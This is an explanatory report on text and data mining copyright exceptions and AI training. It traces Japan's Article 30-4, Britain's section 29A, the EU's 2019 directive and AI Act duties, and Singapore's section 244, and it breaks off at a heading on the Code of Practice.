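# What disputes over text and data mining rules show about regulating fast-moving AI

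## What text and data mining is, and how copyright law can treat it

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text, images or data to find patterns. A computer usually has to copy the material before analysing it, and copyright law gives the owner of a work control over copying. Several countries have therefore created statutory copyright exceptions that let people copy works for TDM without the owners' permission. Most of these exceptions are older than today's chatbots and image generators. AI developers now cite the exceptions as permission to train models on billions of works, and many owners of those works disagree.

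The European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which Kochetkov (2026) quotes in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, defines text and data mining (TDM) as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital ..." to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Medical researchers have used TDM to look for drug interactions. Two medicines can interact when one blocks the enzyme that breaks the other down, but the evidence needed to identify such pairs is scattered across a huge number of papers. Duke, Han and colleagues (2012), in *Literature Based Drug Interaction Prediction with Clinical Assessment Using Electronic Medical Records*, used software to search the abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for experiments on which drugs depend on which enzymes and which drugs block them. Human curators then extracted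 the details. This produced 232 drugs and 13,197 pairs that might interact. The records of more than 800,000 patients showed that people had taken 3,670 of those pairs together. Five pairs, including a common allergy medicine taken with a common cholesterol medicine, raised the risk of muscle disease by more than the sum of the two drugs' separate risks. No clinical study had yet examined how the drugs in any of the five pairs affect each other's levels in the body.

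### Facts, expression and the right to copy

That study used the facts in the papers, not their wording. This matters because copyright protects the way an author expresses something but leaves facts, ideas and methods free for anyone to use. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a journalist, who may report the facts in another journalist's article as long as the new article does not copy the original's creative choices of wording.

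A person can learn those facts from a printed newspaper without copying anything, but software has to copy the article, including its prose, before it can extract them. That copying falls under the reproduction right, the owner's exclusive right to make or authorise copies. In the EU, this right covers temporary copies, partial copies and copies in any form. Copyright therefore applies to TDM because of an intermediate technical step, regardless of what the analysis takes from the work.

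Supporters of broad exceptions build on this point. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) reports Meta's argument that the purpose of training is to identify language patterns across a large body of content, not to reproduce protectable expression. In *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, Stober and Dornis (2025) argue that TDM exceptions should not cover generative training, because software that detects a song's key or tempo yields knowledge about the song, whereas developers train a generative model to produce new material that resembles the training data. This distinction is clear for a music generator but harder to apply to a language model that customers use both to sort support tickets and to write song lyrics.

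### One news article in AI training

Suppose a newspaper puts an article on its open website. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, downloads the page. The crawler often belongs to a third party such as Common Crawl, which hosts billions of pages for others to use, and the AI developer then downloads its own copy. At least two copies exist before training starts, perhaps in different countries, and each country's law governs the copying that happens there. The U.S. Copyright Office found that these steps clearly involve the reproduction right, and most of those who sent it comments agreed or did not dispute this.

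The developer makes more copies while storing the dataset, as it removes duplicates, filters out poor material, converts formats and moves the data to faster machines. Deleting every copy afterwards does not undo an infringement, and major developers often keep their datasets for later projects.

Next, software breaks the article into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a number. Under British law, a version of a work in any form counts as a copy if it keeps the work's original creative expression. A tokenised article does, because it still has all the words in order. The UK government regards it as an open question whether heavily compressed images do too.

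During training, the computer loads the text in batches. The model predicts the next word, and the software compares the prediction with the real word and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The copy in working memory may be too short-lived to count as a copy under US law. One US appeals court found no fixed copy in a buffer that held pieces of a broadcast for no more than 1.2 seconds. How long the training copy lasts depends on the developer's hardware and software, and its duration may matter little given the earlier copies.

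The most disputed point is whether the finished model contains the flood article. A single article normally has a tiny influence on the weights, and Google describes its models as networks of "learned relationships", not databases. But a model trained many times on the same passage can memorise it. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that weights infringe only where the model has retained substantial protectable expression from a work. This matters a lot for models that anyone can download, because if the weights hold a copy of the article, every download may make another.

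The last possible copy is in the output. A chatbot's answer probably infringes if it repeats the article nearly word for word, but generally does not if it gives the height of the water in fresh words. Many chatbots also fetch pages when a user asks a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which makes new copies separate from any made in training. The first generative AI case at the EU's highest court concerns such retrieval. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The court's adviser, Maciej Szpunar, found that real-time reuse of press articles can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). He was more permissive about training. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports his view that the EU's TDM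 exception usually covers it if the developer had lawful access to the works. The court has not yet ruled.

### The three-step test

International copyright treaties limit the exceptions a country may make to copyright. Under the three-step test, an exception must apply only to certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the rights holder (the author, publisher, label or other owner).

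Each phrase can be disputed. An exception for all commercial analysis of all published works may not count as a special case. If publishers routinely sell licences for AI training, training without one may conflict with their normal exploitation of the works, so an exception that passed the test before that market existed could become harder to defend as the market grows. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) considers all three conditions and concludes that the test does not call for a different reading of the EU exception.

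### A ladder of rules

Within those limits, governments can choose among six broad kinds of rule. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that no rule maximises the benefits to AI firms and rights holders at once, and that each divides gains and losses in a different proportion. This is hard to dispute, though considering only two groups obscures some of the people who bear the losses.

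The strictest rule requires a licence in every case, so rights holders can refuse or charge AI developers for use. Little of that money may reach the people who made the works. The Creators' Rights Alliance, a British umbrella group, told the UK government that few licensing deals had benefited individual creators. Small developers may lose as well, because the companies best placed to comply already own large collections or can afford to license them. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, warned in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe into a licensing economy where foreign multinationals provide AI as a service and the questions of consent and revenue remain unsolved.

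British copyright law has an exception for non-commercial research. The Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) explains that researchers may copy any work for analysis if they have lawful access to it, meaning the right to read it, and that publishers cannot enforce contract terms forbidding this. The exception benefits universities, while publishers keep their subscription income but cannot charge again for mining. Companies still need a licence. Joint projects between universities and companies are harder to classify. *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration* (Davis, Wiegers and colleagues, 2013) describes how an academic database and a drug company worked through 88,000 text-mined articles together. Under a rule like Britain's, somebody would have to decide whether such work is commercial.

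Under a commercial exception with an opt-out, such as the EU's, anyone may mine lawfully accessible works for profit unless the rights holder has reserved the rights. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. AI developers can therefore mine works by default, and rights holders have to act to prevent it. A large publisher can manage reservations across its catalogue and then sell licences, but this is much harder for an illustrator whose pictures circulate on other people's websites.

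Singapore's exception covers commercial use and gives rights holders no opt-out. The user needs lawful access, but the exception still applies if the source was an infringing copy and the user did not know it. Developers gain most under this approach. Rights holders can charge for access or object to outputs, but they cannot sell permission to train. Japan's exception also lacks a formal opt-out, but guidance from its Agency for Cultural Affairs comes close to creating one. The guidance excludes from the exception datasets sold for analysis and material that the owner restricts by technical means, including a website's file listing pages that crawlers should avoid.

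Fair use, the American defence, fits the ladder only loosely. Courts weigh four factors after the copying has happened, so one ruling may leave a developer as free as it would be in Singapore, while another may require it to get a licence. Until the law is settled, both sides face legal fees and uncertainty, which a large company can bear more easily than a start-up or a freelance writer.

A statutory licence lets people use copyrighted works without the rights holders' permission, provided they pay a fee. India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed one for AI training in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and a government agency would distribute their fees through collecting societies, which license works and collect payment on behalf of many rights holders. Rights holders would lose the right to refuse but would receive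 money without having to sue or negotiate, so whether they benefited overall would depend on the rate.

### What the parties want

Creators ask for consent, payment and credit. One artist wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office that unregulated AI tools were threatening their ability to find work, and objected that others could, without permission, use art posted online to build a career. Lawmakers have done least about credit. Kochetkov coded forty laws, rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 and found none that gives authors a general right to be credited when developers train on their works.

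Publishers, record labels and image libraries also want consent to be required, but they have catalogues to license and a market to protect. Many told the British government that existing law made licensing possible and needed no change. Collecting societies stand to gain from any rule that sends payment through collective schemes, and British societies have been developing a collective licence for AI training.

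AI developers want to train on publicly available material without negotiating for each work. The venture capital firm a16z told the U.S. Copyright Office that copyright liability would kill or significantly hamper the development of AI models and probably cause the United States to lose its lead. Some developers can move their work abroad more easily than others. Large firms told the UK government that they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States, while many British start-ups adapt existing models to specialist tasks and would find it harder to move that work.

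Universities and libraries want to analyse works they can already read. Their staff also write papers that developers use for training, so academics have interests on both sides of the dispute. Ministries tend to want both the creative sector and the AI sector to thrive. The British government said in March 2026 that it wanted both, but that it had found no consensus on how to achieve this.

### Three explanations for what governments did

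The same announcement shows why outcomes are hard to explain. Britain dropped its preferred option, a commercial exception with an opt-out, and cited strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and a fast-changing international context. Those reasons roughly match three explanations, which are industry pressure, evidence and regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules to attract or keep business that could go to another country. Official reasons alone are not enough to show which explanation is right. The order of events and comparisons across countries are better guides.

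If evidence drove the outcomes, governments should have changed course after new findings, such as an impact assessment (a published estimate of a rule's costs and benefits), and in the direction the findings supported. A reversal without new evidence would count against this explanation, as would an assessment that officials commissioned after the decision. A government that waits because it knows too little is also responding to evidence, but it risks acting too late. Kochetkov relates the copyright disputes to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but hard to redirect by the time they are clear.

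Industry pressure covers lobbying by technology companies and creative industries. It is a stronger explanation if policy shifted soon after a campaign, if the final text followed one side's submissions, or if outcomes varied with how well each side had organised. It is a weaker one if a government overrode the better-organised side, or if similar campaigns in two countries ended differently for reasons unrelated to lobbying. The number of submissions is a poor measure of pressure, since many can repeat the same text. Many of the 11,520 responses to Britain's consultation repeated or built on template letters.

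If governments compete through regulation, we would expect them to loosen their rules after rivals do, and to cite those rivals as a reason. Australia's announcement in October 2025 that it would not introduce a TDM exception counts against this, because Japan and Singapore already had permissive rules. Copyright law may not decide where developers train their models, since computing resources and energy costs also matter, so ministers may loosen a rule for fear of losing investment that would never have moved.

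## How the first exceptions were written, 2009 to 2021

Governments wrote the main TDM exceptions between 2009 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The drafters were mostly thinking of scientists, search engines and data companies, and they assumed that copying a work for a computer to analyse would not compete with selling it to people. The limits on the exceptions differed by country, sometimes because the drafters wanted to protect rights holders and sometimes because another law required them. People have argued about AI training within those limits ever since.

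### Japan: use without enjoyment

Japan acted first, in 2009, when its parliament added Article 47-7 to the Copyright Act. The article let people copy works in order to analyse information by computer. Companies could rely on it, and it already covered a good deal of AI training. *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning*, published by the Japanese law firm Storia Law while the article was still in force, explained that a business could lawfully use other people's works for machine learning if it carried out the whole process itself, up to and including building the model.

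Article 47-7 left a gap because it did not let one company prepare a training dataset for another company's model. A data supplier therefore needed permission to collect pictures for a customer, although the customer could have collected the same pictures without it.

Japan's parliament replaced the provision in 2018 with Article 30-4, which took effect in 2019. The change followed a long debate in which technology companies asked for a general defence like American fair use and rights holders' groups opposed one. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) describes the result as less general than fair use but more flexible than Japan's earlier defences, and able to cover some uses that new technology might bring.

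The *Copyright Act* (1970), in Japanese Law Translation's English text, lets people use a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" as long as their purpose is not "to personally enjoy or cause another person to enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments it expresses. Someone who watches a film at home enjoys it in this sense, while an engineer who plays it to test a new recorder does not. The article gives three examples of use without enjoyment: testing recording technology, data analysis, and computer processing in which no human perceives the work's expression. Data analysis means extracting, comparing or classifying elements such as language, sounds or images from a large number of works. The rule also covers any other use whose purpose is not enjoyment.

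*The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes* (an article on the 2018 amendment) sets out the theory behind this, which is that such uses fall outside the inherent scope of copyright because they do not reduce the owner's opportunities to earn compensation. People buy a novel to read it, so a copy that nobody reads does not replace a sale. This reasoning is harder to accept for a model that writes stories on request than for software that counts words, because some of the model's users may buy fewer novels.

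The exception in Article 30-4 does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", which depends on the kind of work, its purpose and how it is used. This limit echoes the last part of the three-step test and leaves courts and officials to decide what counts as unreasonable. The question came up early, when Storia Law considered a dataset for a model of a certain style of character. The firm concluded that compiling the dataset was data analysis, but it thought the limit would rule out the exception because people could also enjoy the material directly.

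Officials later used the test of purpose as well. According to *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright*, by the Australian collecting society Copyright Agency, the Japanese authorities regard collecting works as a use for enjoyment if the purpose is to train a model to generate similar works or to carry out retrieval-augmented generation. Japan could therefore narrow its exception through guidance, without amending the statute.

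Article 30-4 does not require lawful access or provide for an opt-out or payment. It also does not settle whether a website's terms of use can forbid what the article allows. Japanese lawyers still debate this question, which Chambers and Partners' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works* calls the "override problem".

### Britain: the Hargreaves review and section 29A

In November 2010 the British prime minister, David Cameron, announced a review of intellectual property law. He said Google's founders felt they could never have started their company in Britain, because a search engine has to copy the web and American fair use gave them more room to do that. Ian Hargreaves, a former newspaper editor, led the review and published its report, the *Review of Intellectual Property and Growth*, in May 2011.

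The government had asked Hargreaves about the benefits of fair use, but his report did not recommend adopting it. Established British businesses were "implacably hostile" to the idea and predicted uncertainty and expensive litigation. Government lawyers expected significant difficulty fitting it into EU law. Companies and investors whom Hargreaves met in Silicon Valley called fair use important, but repeatedly said that their success owed more to attitudes to risk and to investor culture than to intellectual property law. Their comments were early evidence against the strongest version of the claim about regulatory competition with which the review had begun.

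The report's main example of the need for TDM was a set of about 1,000 old papers on malaria. In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors infected tens of thousands of patients with malaria to treat neurosyphilis, and their papers recorded much about malaria that nobody could ethically learn that way again. A research unit in Thailand wanted to make the papers available to other scientists, but many of them had appeared in journals that no longer existed, and it was often impossible to find out who owned the copyright. Researchers would also have needed permission from the owners they could find before using software to look for patterns in the papers. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity that supported the unit, told the review that 87 per cent of the material in Britain's main medical research database could not lawfully be mined.

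Hargreaves drew from this the general principle that copyright should not block uses that technology makes possible and that do not "directly trade on the underlying creative and expressive purpose" of a work. The report called these uses "non-consumptive" and gave data mining and search indexing as examples. The reasoning is close to Japan's idea of enjoyment, and both assume that such uses do not compete with the normal exploitation of the work.

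EU law stood in the way of a general rule. Member states could adopt only the exceptions on a closed list in a 2001 directive, which allowed a research exception only for non-commercial purposes. *Fair dealing v fair use*, by the British law firm Stevens & Bolton, notes that Britain's research exception had been broader until 31 October 2003, when the country brought its law into line with the directive. Hargreaves therefore proposed that Britain introduce an exception for non-commercial mining in the interim and press the EU for one that covered commercial mining. Britain should also seek a broader EU exception for non-consumptive uses, he argued, because a system in which every new technology "waits years for a bespoke exception" would be a poor second best.

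#### The consultation

The government consulted on the interim exception from December 2011. Out-Law's *Publishers and researchers clash over 'data mining' copyright exception*, a report by a legal news service, summarises the responses. Researchers and their institutions argued that copyright was never meant to restrict the use of data, that they supplied the value that mining added, and that licensing did not work at scale. Publishers replied that demand was low, that they met most requests, and that they were working together on better licences. They also worried about the security of their content and said an unpaid exception would remove the incentive to convert articles into suitable formats. Opponents also said it was too soon to regulate a new and fast-developing sector.

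Each side had some evidence, but little of it was financial. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Exception for copying of works for use by text and data analytics* (2012), the impact assessment for the measure, put costs and benefits at zero because officials lacked the data to estimate them. Nobody had told the government how much publishers earned from mining licences or how many they granted. The best evidence concerned the cost of asking for permission. Wellcome found 1,112 articles with "malaria" in the title that researchers could not mine without permission. They came from 187 journals, and if each request took a junior researcher an hour, asking them all would have cost almost £4,000. Widening the search to every article that mentioned malaria raised the estimated cost to £18,630.

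The government highlighted a weaker figure. JISC, a body that supports digital technology in British universities, calculated that if an exception made academics 2 per cent more productive, the time saved would be worth between £123.5 million and £156.8 million a year. The UK Government's *Modernising Copyright*, which announced the decision in December 2012, referred to evidence that an exception would benefit researchers by £124 million a year, which matches the bottom of JISC's range. But JISC had assumed the 2 per cent for illustration, and according to the impact assessment, there was little robust evidence on how mining affects productivity.

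Fear of losing work to other countries was also part of the case for the exception. Several respondents quoted Victor Henning of Mendeley, which made software for managing research papers. Henning said that legal uncertainty in Britain had led the company to explore running text-mining projects through its American subsidiary, which could mean creating future jobs there. The impact assessment cited this as evidence for the exception, though an exception limited to non-commercial research would not obviously have helped a company like Mendeley. Some respondents told the government that only an exception covering commercial research would be effective.

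#### The wording of section 29A

Parliament added section 29A to the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, effective 1 June 2014. A person with lawful access to a work may copy it for "a computational analysis of anything recorded in the work". The analysis must be for "the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose", and the copy must acknowledge the source unless that is impossible. Anyone who passes the copy to another person or uses it for another purpose without the copyright owner's permission infringes copyright. Subsection (5) makes a contract term unenforceable to the extent that it prevents or restricts copying that the section allows.

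The government had published a draft for comment in June 2013, and the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Technical Review of Draft Legislation on Copyright Exceptions* explains what changed. Some respondents thought the draft's phrase "electronic analysis" was tied too closely to one technology, so the office changed "electronic" to "computational". It declined to add "scientific" before "research" because readers might have thought the section excluded the humanities. It also declined to define "non-commercial", saying that the term had long been in use and nobody had shown that people misunderstood it.

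Respondents argued most about contracts. Some doubted that EU law and the copyright treaties allowed Britain to override them. The office answered that the 2001 directive did not restrict national contract law and that the override passed the three-step test. Publishers could still limit how much a user downloaded when necessary to keep their systems secure and stable, as long as any effect on mining was incidental. Without the override, a publisher could have sold a university a subscription that forbade the mining Parliament had just allowed.

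Two gaps in the section mattered later. Because it restricts passing on copies, one university could not simply give its dataset to another. Japan removed a similar problem in 2018. The section also has no rule on the outputs of an analysis. Some respondents had asked for one, but the office expected outputs to be factual and therefore free of copyright, so it thought a clarification would only restate existing law.

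### The European Union: from universities to everyone

The case for a commercial exception then moved to Brussels, as Hargreaves had recommended. In an expert report on mining in Europe, Hargreaves, Guibault and colleagues (2014) estimated that widespread use of mining would add tens of billions of euros to the EU's gross domestic product. They also warned that European researchers appeared to use it less than their main competitors did. In May 2015 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a strategy that addressed the issue. According to Science Europe (2016), an association of research organisations, the strategy named both commercial and non-commercial research among the activities that unclear rules might hold back.

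The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on copyright in the Digital Single Market* (2016) was narrower than the strategy had suggested. The Commission had compared four options for TDM:

- self-regulation by industry
- a mandatory exception for non-commercial scientific research
- a mandatory exception for scientific research, including commercial research, but only for certain users
- a mandatory exception with no restriction on who could use it

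The European Commission chose the third option as the most proportionate. A university could therefore mine works for a commercial project, alone or in partnership with a company, but a start-up could not use the exception on its own, even for the same research. CLARIN's *EC's proposal for the Directive on Copyright* reproduces the operative clause, which covered copies "made by research organisations" of works "to which they have lawful access for the purposes of scientific research".

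The Commission gave two main reasons for acting. Universities were unsure what the law allowed, partly because their subscriptions might forbid mining, and the EU would become less competitive in research if nobody resolved the uncertainty. The Commission recognised that mining was already common across the digital economy but singled out the benefits to research. It expected the conditions of its exceptions to ensure that rights holders would "suffer minimal harm".

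#### Pressure to widen the proposal

Critics soon objected to which users the exception covered. *An EU text and data mining exception* (2017), a post on the intellectual property law blog IPKat, observed that the Commission had promised a favourable environment for start-ups and small firms and then left them out. CSC, a Finnish computing centre that serves researchers, asked in its *Proposal for a directive on copyright in the Digital Single Market* for the exception to extend "all the way to commercial actors", and warned that the Commission's version would create barriers for data-based industry.

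The provision that became Article 4 began with a more technical problem. EU law already permitted some temporary copies made during a technical process, but copies made for mining might not meet all of its conditions. In 2017 the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws, discussed an additional exception for such copies, for example when the content was publicly available online. Each country could choose whether to adopt it. The opt-out was there from the start, since the exception would apply only if rights holders had not expressly reserved the use of their works for mining. The text concerned temporary copies rather than datasets that a company might keep for years.

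Governments paid attention to the optional mining exception, which was by then Article 3a. A paper from the Council of the European Union (2018) shows that when its presidency put questions to national officials that April, it concentrated on three articles, this one and the much better-known proposals on press publishers' rights and on platforms that host users' uploads.

The European Parliament worked on a similar idea at the same time. *Draft compromise amendments on Text and data mining* (2018), dated 24 May, proposed a mandatory exception for works lawfully available online unless the rights holder had reserved them in a machine-readable format. Newspaper and magazine publishers could have withdrawn everything in their publications by adding their websites to a central online list. Miners would have had to delete their copies as soon as they no longer needed them. The final directive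 kept the machine-readable reservation but dropped the central list.

National governments agreed their negotiating position the next day. *Coreper agrees common position on text of draft DSM Directive* (2018), a summary by a copyright blog, reports that they ruled out compensation for the research exception because the exception would cause rights holders only "minimal harm". They kept the additional exception optional. Communia (2018), which campaigns for a larger public domain, attributed the narrowness of the main research exception to a group of Mediterranean governments and the optional exception to "more forward-looking Member States". It said the Council's approach conflicted with the EU's ambitions in machine learning and AI.

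In *EARE's position on the COREPER agreement on the Copyright Directive* (2018), the European Alliance for Research Excellence, a coalition of research and technology interests, called an exception covering all users a good step at a time when the EU was investing heavily in AI. But it objected to the paragraph that let rights holders withdraw their works. Publishers and other content owners stood to benefit from that paragraph because it preserved their ability to sell mining licences to companies.

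Negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission began on 2 October 2018 (Council of the European Union, 2018). In January 2019, the Council still listed whether Article 3a should be optional or mandatory as an open question (Council of the European Union, 2019). The negotiators made it mandatory and removed the restriction to temporary copies, and it became Article 4 of the directive that the EU adopted in April. Both changes became far more important once companies began to build large training datasets. An optional exception would have allowed some member states to keep requiring licences, and one limited to temporary copies would have been a poor basis for storing billions of works.

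#### Articles 3 and 4 compared

Article 3 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) covers copies that research organisations and cultural heritage institutions make for scientific research. The Commission's 2016 text had left out the heritage institutions, which are mainly publicly accessible libraries, museums and archives. Article 4 does not restrict who may mine or why, so it is in effect a commercial exception, although universities and private individuals can use it too.

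Both articles require lawful access, although Article 4 words the condition as "lawfully accessible" works. Article 4 does not allow a company to bypass a paywall.

The rules on keeping copies differ more. Research organisations must store their copies securely but may keep them for scientific research, including to verify results. Under Article 4, people may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, but the directive does not define when mining ends. Stober and Dornis observe that treating mining as a continuing process seems to be common practice, which makes the time limit much less restrictive.

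The largest difference is the opt-out. Article 4 does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is publicly available online. The drafters did not set a technical standard for these reservations, which caused trouble later. Article 3 has no opt-out, and Article 4 does not affect it, so a newspaper can reserve its rights against companies but not against a university.

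The directive makes contract terms that conflict with Article 3 unenforceable. It does not do the same for Article 4, because rights holders can use a contract to reserve their rights. Article 3 does let rights holders protect the security and integrity of their networks and databases, provided they do no more than necessary. Article 4 does not need such a clause because rights holders can opt out of it.

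Member states had until 7 June 2021 to put both articles into national law, almost five years after the Commission's proposal. A separate dispute arose over whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models.

### Singapore: training in the definition

Singapore passed its Copyright Act in 2021, when the Japanese and European texts were already available as models. Its Ministry of Law and intellectual property office had proposed a mining exception in 2019 after a public consultation. Section 243 of the Act defines "computational data analysis" to include using a computer program to identify, extract and analyse information from a work. The term also includes using the work as an example of a type of information to improve how a program functions with that type of information. The Act's example of this second activity is using images to train a program to recognise images.

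Section 244 allows anyone to copy a work, commercially or not, for computational data analysis or to prepare it for such analysis. They must have lawful access to the work and may not use the copy for anything else. They may share it only so that others can verify the results or collaborate on related research or study. This is more generous than Britain's rule on sharing copies but less generous than Japan's, which lets a company prepare datasets for other people's models.

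Another provision of the Act voids contract terms that exclude or restrict the exception. A publisher can still set other conditions of access, and someone who breaks them may lose lawful access and with it the protection of section 244. It is not always clear which terms are void, because a ban on all automated downloading may have much the same effect as a void term that forbids analysis, without mentioning analysis. The Singapore Academy of Law (2026) discusses such indirect restrictions in a report that proposes reforms.

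Singapore's drafters did not include an opt-out, payment to rights holders, or a general limit like Japan's on uses that would unreasonably harm the owner.

### How the provisions differ

| Provision | Purpose | Users | Lawful access | Opt-out | Contract override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Article 30-4 (2018) | Any use without the purpose of enjoying the work, including data analysis | Anyone | No express condition | None in the statute | Unsettled |
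| Britain, section 29A (2014) | Non-commercial research | Anyone | Required | None | Yes |
| EU, Article 3 (2019) | Scientific research | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Required | None | Yes |
| EU, Article 4 (2019) | Any TDM | Anyone | Required | Yes, by machine-readable means for online content | No |
| Singapore, section 244 (2021) | Computational data analysis, including commercial analysis | Anyone | Required | None | Yes |

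Singapore's drafters clearly foresaw machine learning, because they included training in the definition and gave an example of it. Japan's 2018 reform also dealt with machine learning, which local lawyers already considered lawful under the 2009 provision when a single business did it. In the EU, the Commission's explanation of its 2016 proposal focused on researchers who wanted to discover new knowledge and trends. But by May 2018, groups that disagreed about the Council's text were discussing it in relation to AI, so the negotiators who made Article 4 mandatory had reason to know that AI companies would use it.

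The British drafters chose the word "computational" to prepare for technology they could not predict. In their impact assessment, they warned that costs and benefits could grow as new applications emerged. They expected the non-commercial limit to contain those costs. They also assumed that people would not abuse the exception "to develop substitutable products" that could replace the original works.

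None of these statutes has a specific rule for software that writes, draws or composes. Even the example in Singapore's statute is a program that recognises images, which does not compete with the photographers whose pictures it learned from. When generative models raised the possibility of such competition, rights holders could respond differently in each place. In Britain they could point to the non-commercial limit, and in the EU they could reserve their rights. In Japan they could argue that a developer's purpose included enjoyment of the work or that the harm was unreasonable. In Singapore they could restrict access to their works, but if a developer had lawful access and met the other conditions, rights holders could only ask the government to change the law.

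## How European law came to apply its 2019 exception to generative AI

Member states had to put Article 4 into national law by June 2021, about seventeen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. EU legislators have never voted directly on whether the article should let developers train generative models, but they passed an AI law in 2024 on the assumption that it covers at least part of the process, and judges have mostly agreed. The EU's working rule is therefore that developers may train generative AI on works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out, but the EU's highest court has not confirmed this.

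### Is training a model text and data mining?

The case for applying Article 4 to AI training starts with the directive's definition of text and data mining, which covers "any" automated analytical technique that generates information and lists patterns, trends and correlations only as examples. Training seems to fit, because it adjusts a model's weights to reflect statistical patterns in a large body of text. The definition does not require that a person read the information or that the analysis stop once it has produced a result. Article 4 also does not limit the purpose of mining, and Recital 18 mentions companies that use it to develop "new applications or technologies".

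One objection is that the law was not conceived for generative AI, as Axel Voss, the German politician who steered the directive through the European Parliament, told the Guardian in February 2025. That is a fair account of 2019. Lobby groups and companies had been discussing Article 4 in relation to AI since at least May 2018, but they mostly had in mind software that classifies, predicts or recognises things. The objection is not decisive by itself, because courts often apply broadly worded laws to inventions that nobody foresaw. It matters more if the drafters' reasons for the exception no longer hold. The Commission had expected its original research exception to do rights holders minimal harm, and nobody had tested that expectation against a product that generates articles or illustrations for sale.

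Stober and Dornis set out a more technical objection in a 2024 study for Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German creators' associations. In their view, mining extracts the information a work contains, while generative training also absorbs the way the author expressed it, including word choice, sentence structure and the composition of a picture. Copyright protects that expression, so they argue that an exception for extracting information should not cover it.

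The main question is whether "information" can include information about expression. A program that identifies an anonymous novelist by measuring sentence length and vocabulary also analyses expression, and most people would call that mining. It is hard to exclude generative training from the definition for analysing expression without also excluding this program. The better distinction may be whether the output replaces the creator's work. The novelist's readers have no reason to replace the novels with a table of sentence lengths, but some of an illustrator's customers may replace the illustrator with an image generator. That is an argument about harm, which belongs under the three-step test more than under the definition of mining.

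The Commission took the broader view as early as March 2023, when Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, told Parliament in a written answer that the directive's exceptions balanced protecting rights holders with allowing text and data mining, including by AI developers.

Poland came closest to excluding generative AI from the mining exceptions. It was late in adopting the directive, and in February 2024 its culture ministry published a draft law under which the exceptions would not cover the creation of generative AI models. The ministry reasoned that when the EU adopted the directive, nobody had fully appreciated what AI could do. The exclusion would have left developers with different rules in Poland and Germany. Critics replied that a member state could not narrow a mandatory EU exception on its own, and the government removed the exclusion before the law passed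 that summer.

### How the AI Act settled part of the question

The Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no rules on copyright. After ChatGPT's release, creators' groups saw the unfinished law as a chance to get some. In April 2023, 42 German associations and unions representing more than 140,000 authors and performers called on the EU to strengthen the draft. In June, Parliament adopted a negotiating position under which developers of generative models would have to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

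France, Germany and Italy wanted fewer binding rules for large models of any kind, and in November 2023 they circulated a paper that favoured codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral also lobbied against regulating the underlying models. In December the negotiators still agreed on binding duties, and they added a duty to respect opt-outs, which had not been in Parliament's position.

Both duties are in Article 53(1) of the final Act and fall on providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products:

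- Under point (c), a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy must identify and respect the rights that owners have reserved under Article 4 of the copyright directive, using state-of-the-art technology where needed.
- Under point (d), a provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

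Point (c) did most to settle the dispute over whether Article 4 covered training. If it did not, developers would need permission for every work, and requiring them to look for the works whose owners had opted out would make little sense. Recital 105 links training to TDM more explicitly, stating that developers may use TDM techniques extensively to retrieve and analyse training content, and that they need authorisation to mine works whose owners have opted out.

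The Act does not directly settle whether Article 4 covers training generative AI. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights or duties. Recital 105 also refers to mining "in this context", which someone who rejects the broad reading could take to mean that developers mine works when they collect and filter data but do something else when they train on it. The Act also leaves the enforcement of copyright law unchanged. Still, anyone who argues that Article 4 has nothing to do with generative AI now has to explain why legislators based a duty on its opt-out in 2024, when they knew what these models could do.

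The Act gave rights holders a regulator concerned with whether developers respected opt-outs, but it also strengthened the argument that developers could use works for free if their owners had not opted out. Creators' groups had asked for transparency so that they could enforce a right to refuse, and the final text made that right depend on opting out.

#### Models trained abroad

Under Recital 106, any provider that sells a general-purpose model in the EU should comply with the duty in point (c), wherever the copying took place, so that nobody gains an advantage by "applying lower copyright standards". This is an explicit attempt to limit regulatory competition, since providers could no longer avoid the duty by moving the training to another country.

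Copyright still depends on where the copying happens. An American developer that ignores a European newspaper's opt-out while training in Texas might therefore breach the AI Act without infringing copyright in the EU. The newspaper could complain to the AI Office, but it might have no claim for damages. Lawyers disagree about how far a recital can extend a duty when the article does not mention foreign training.

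### The Code of Practice

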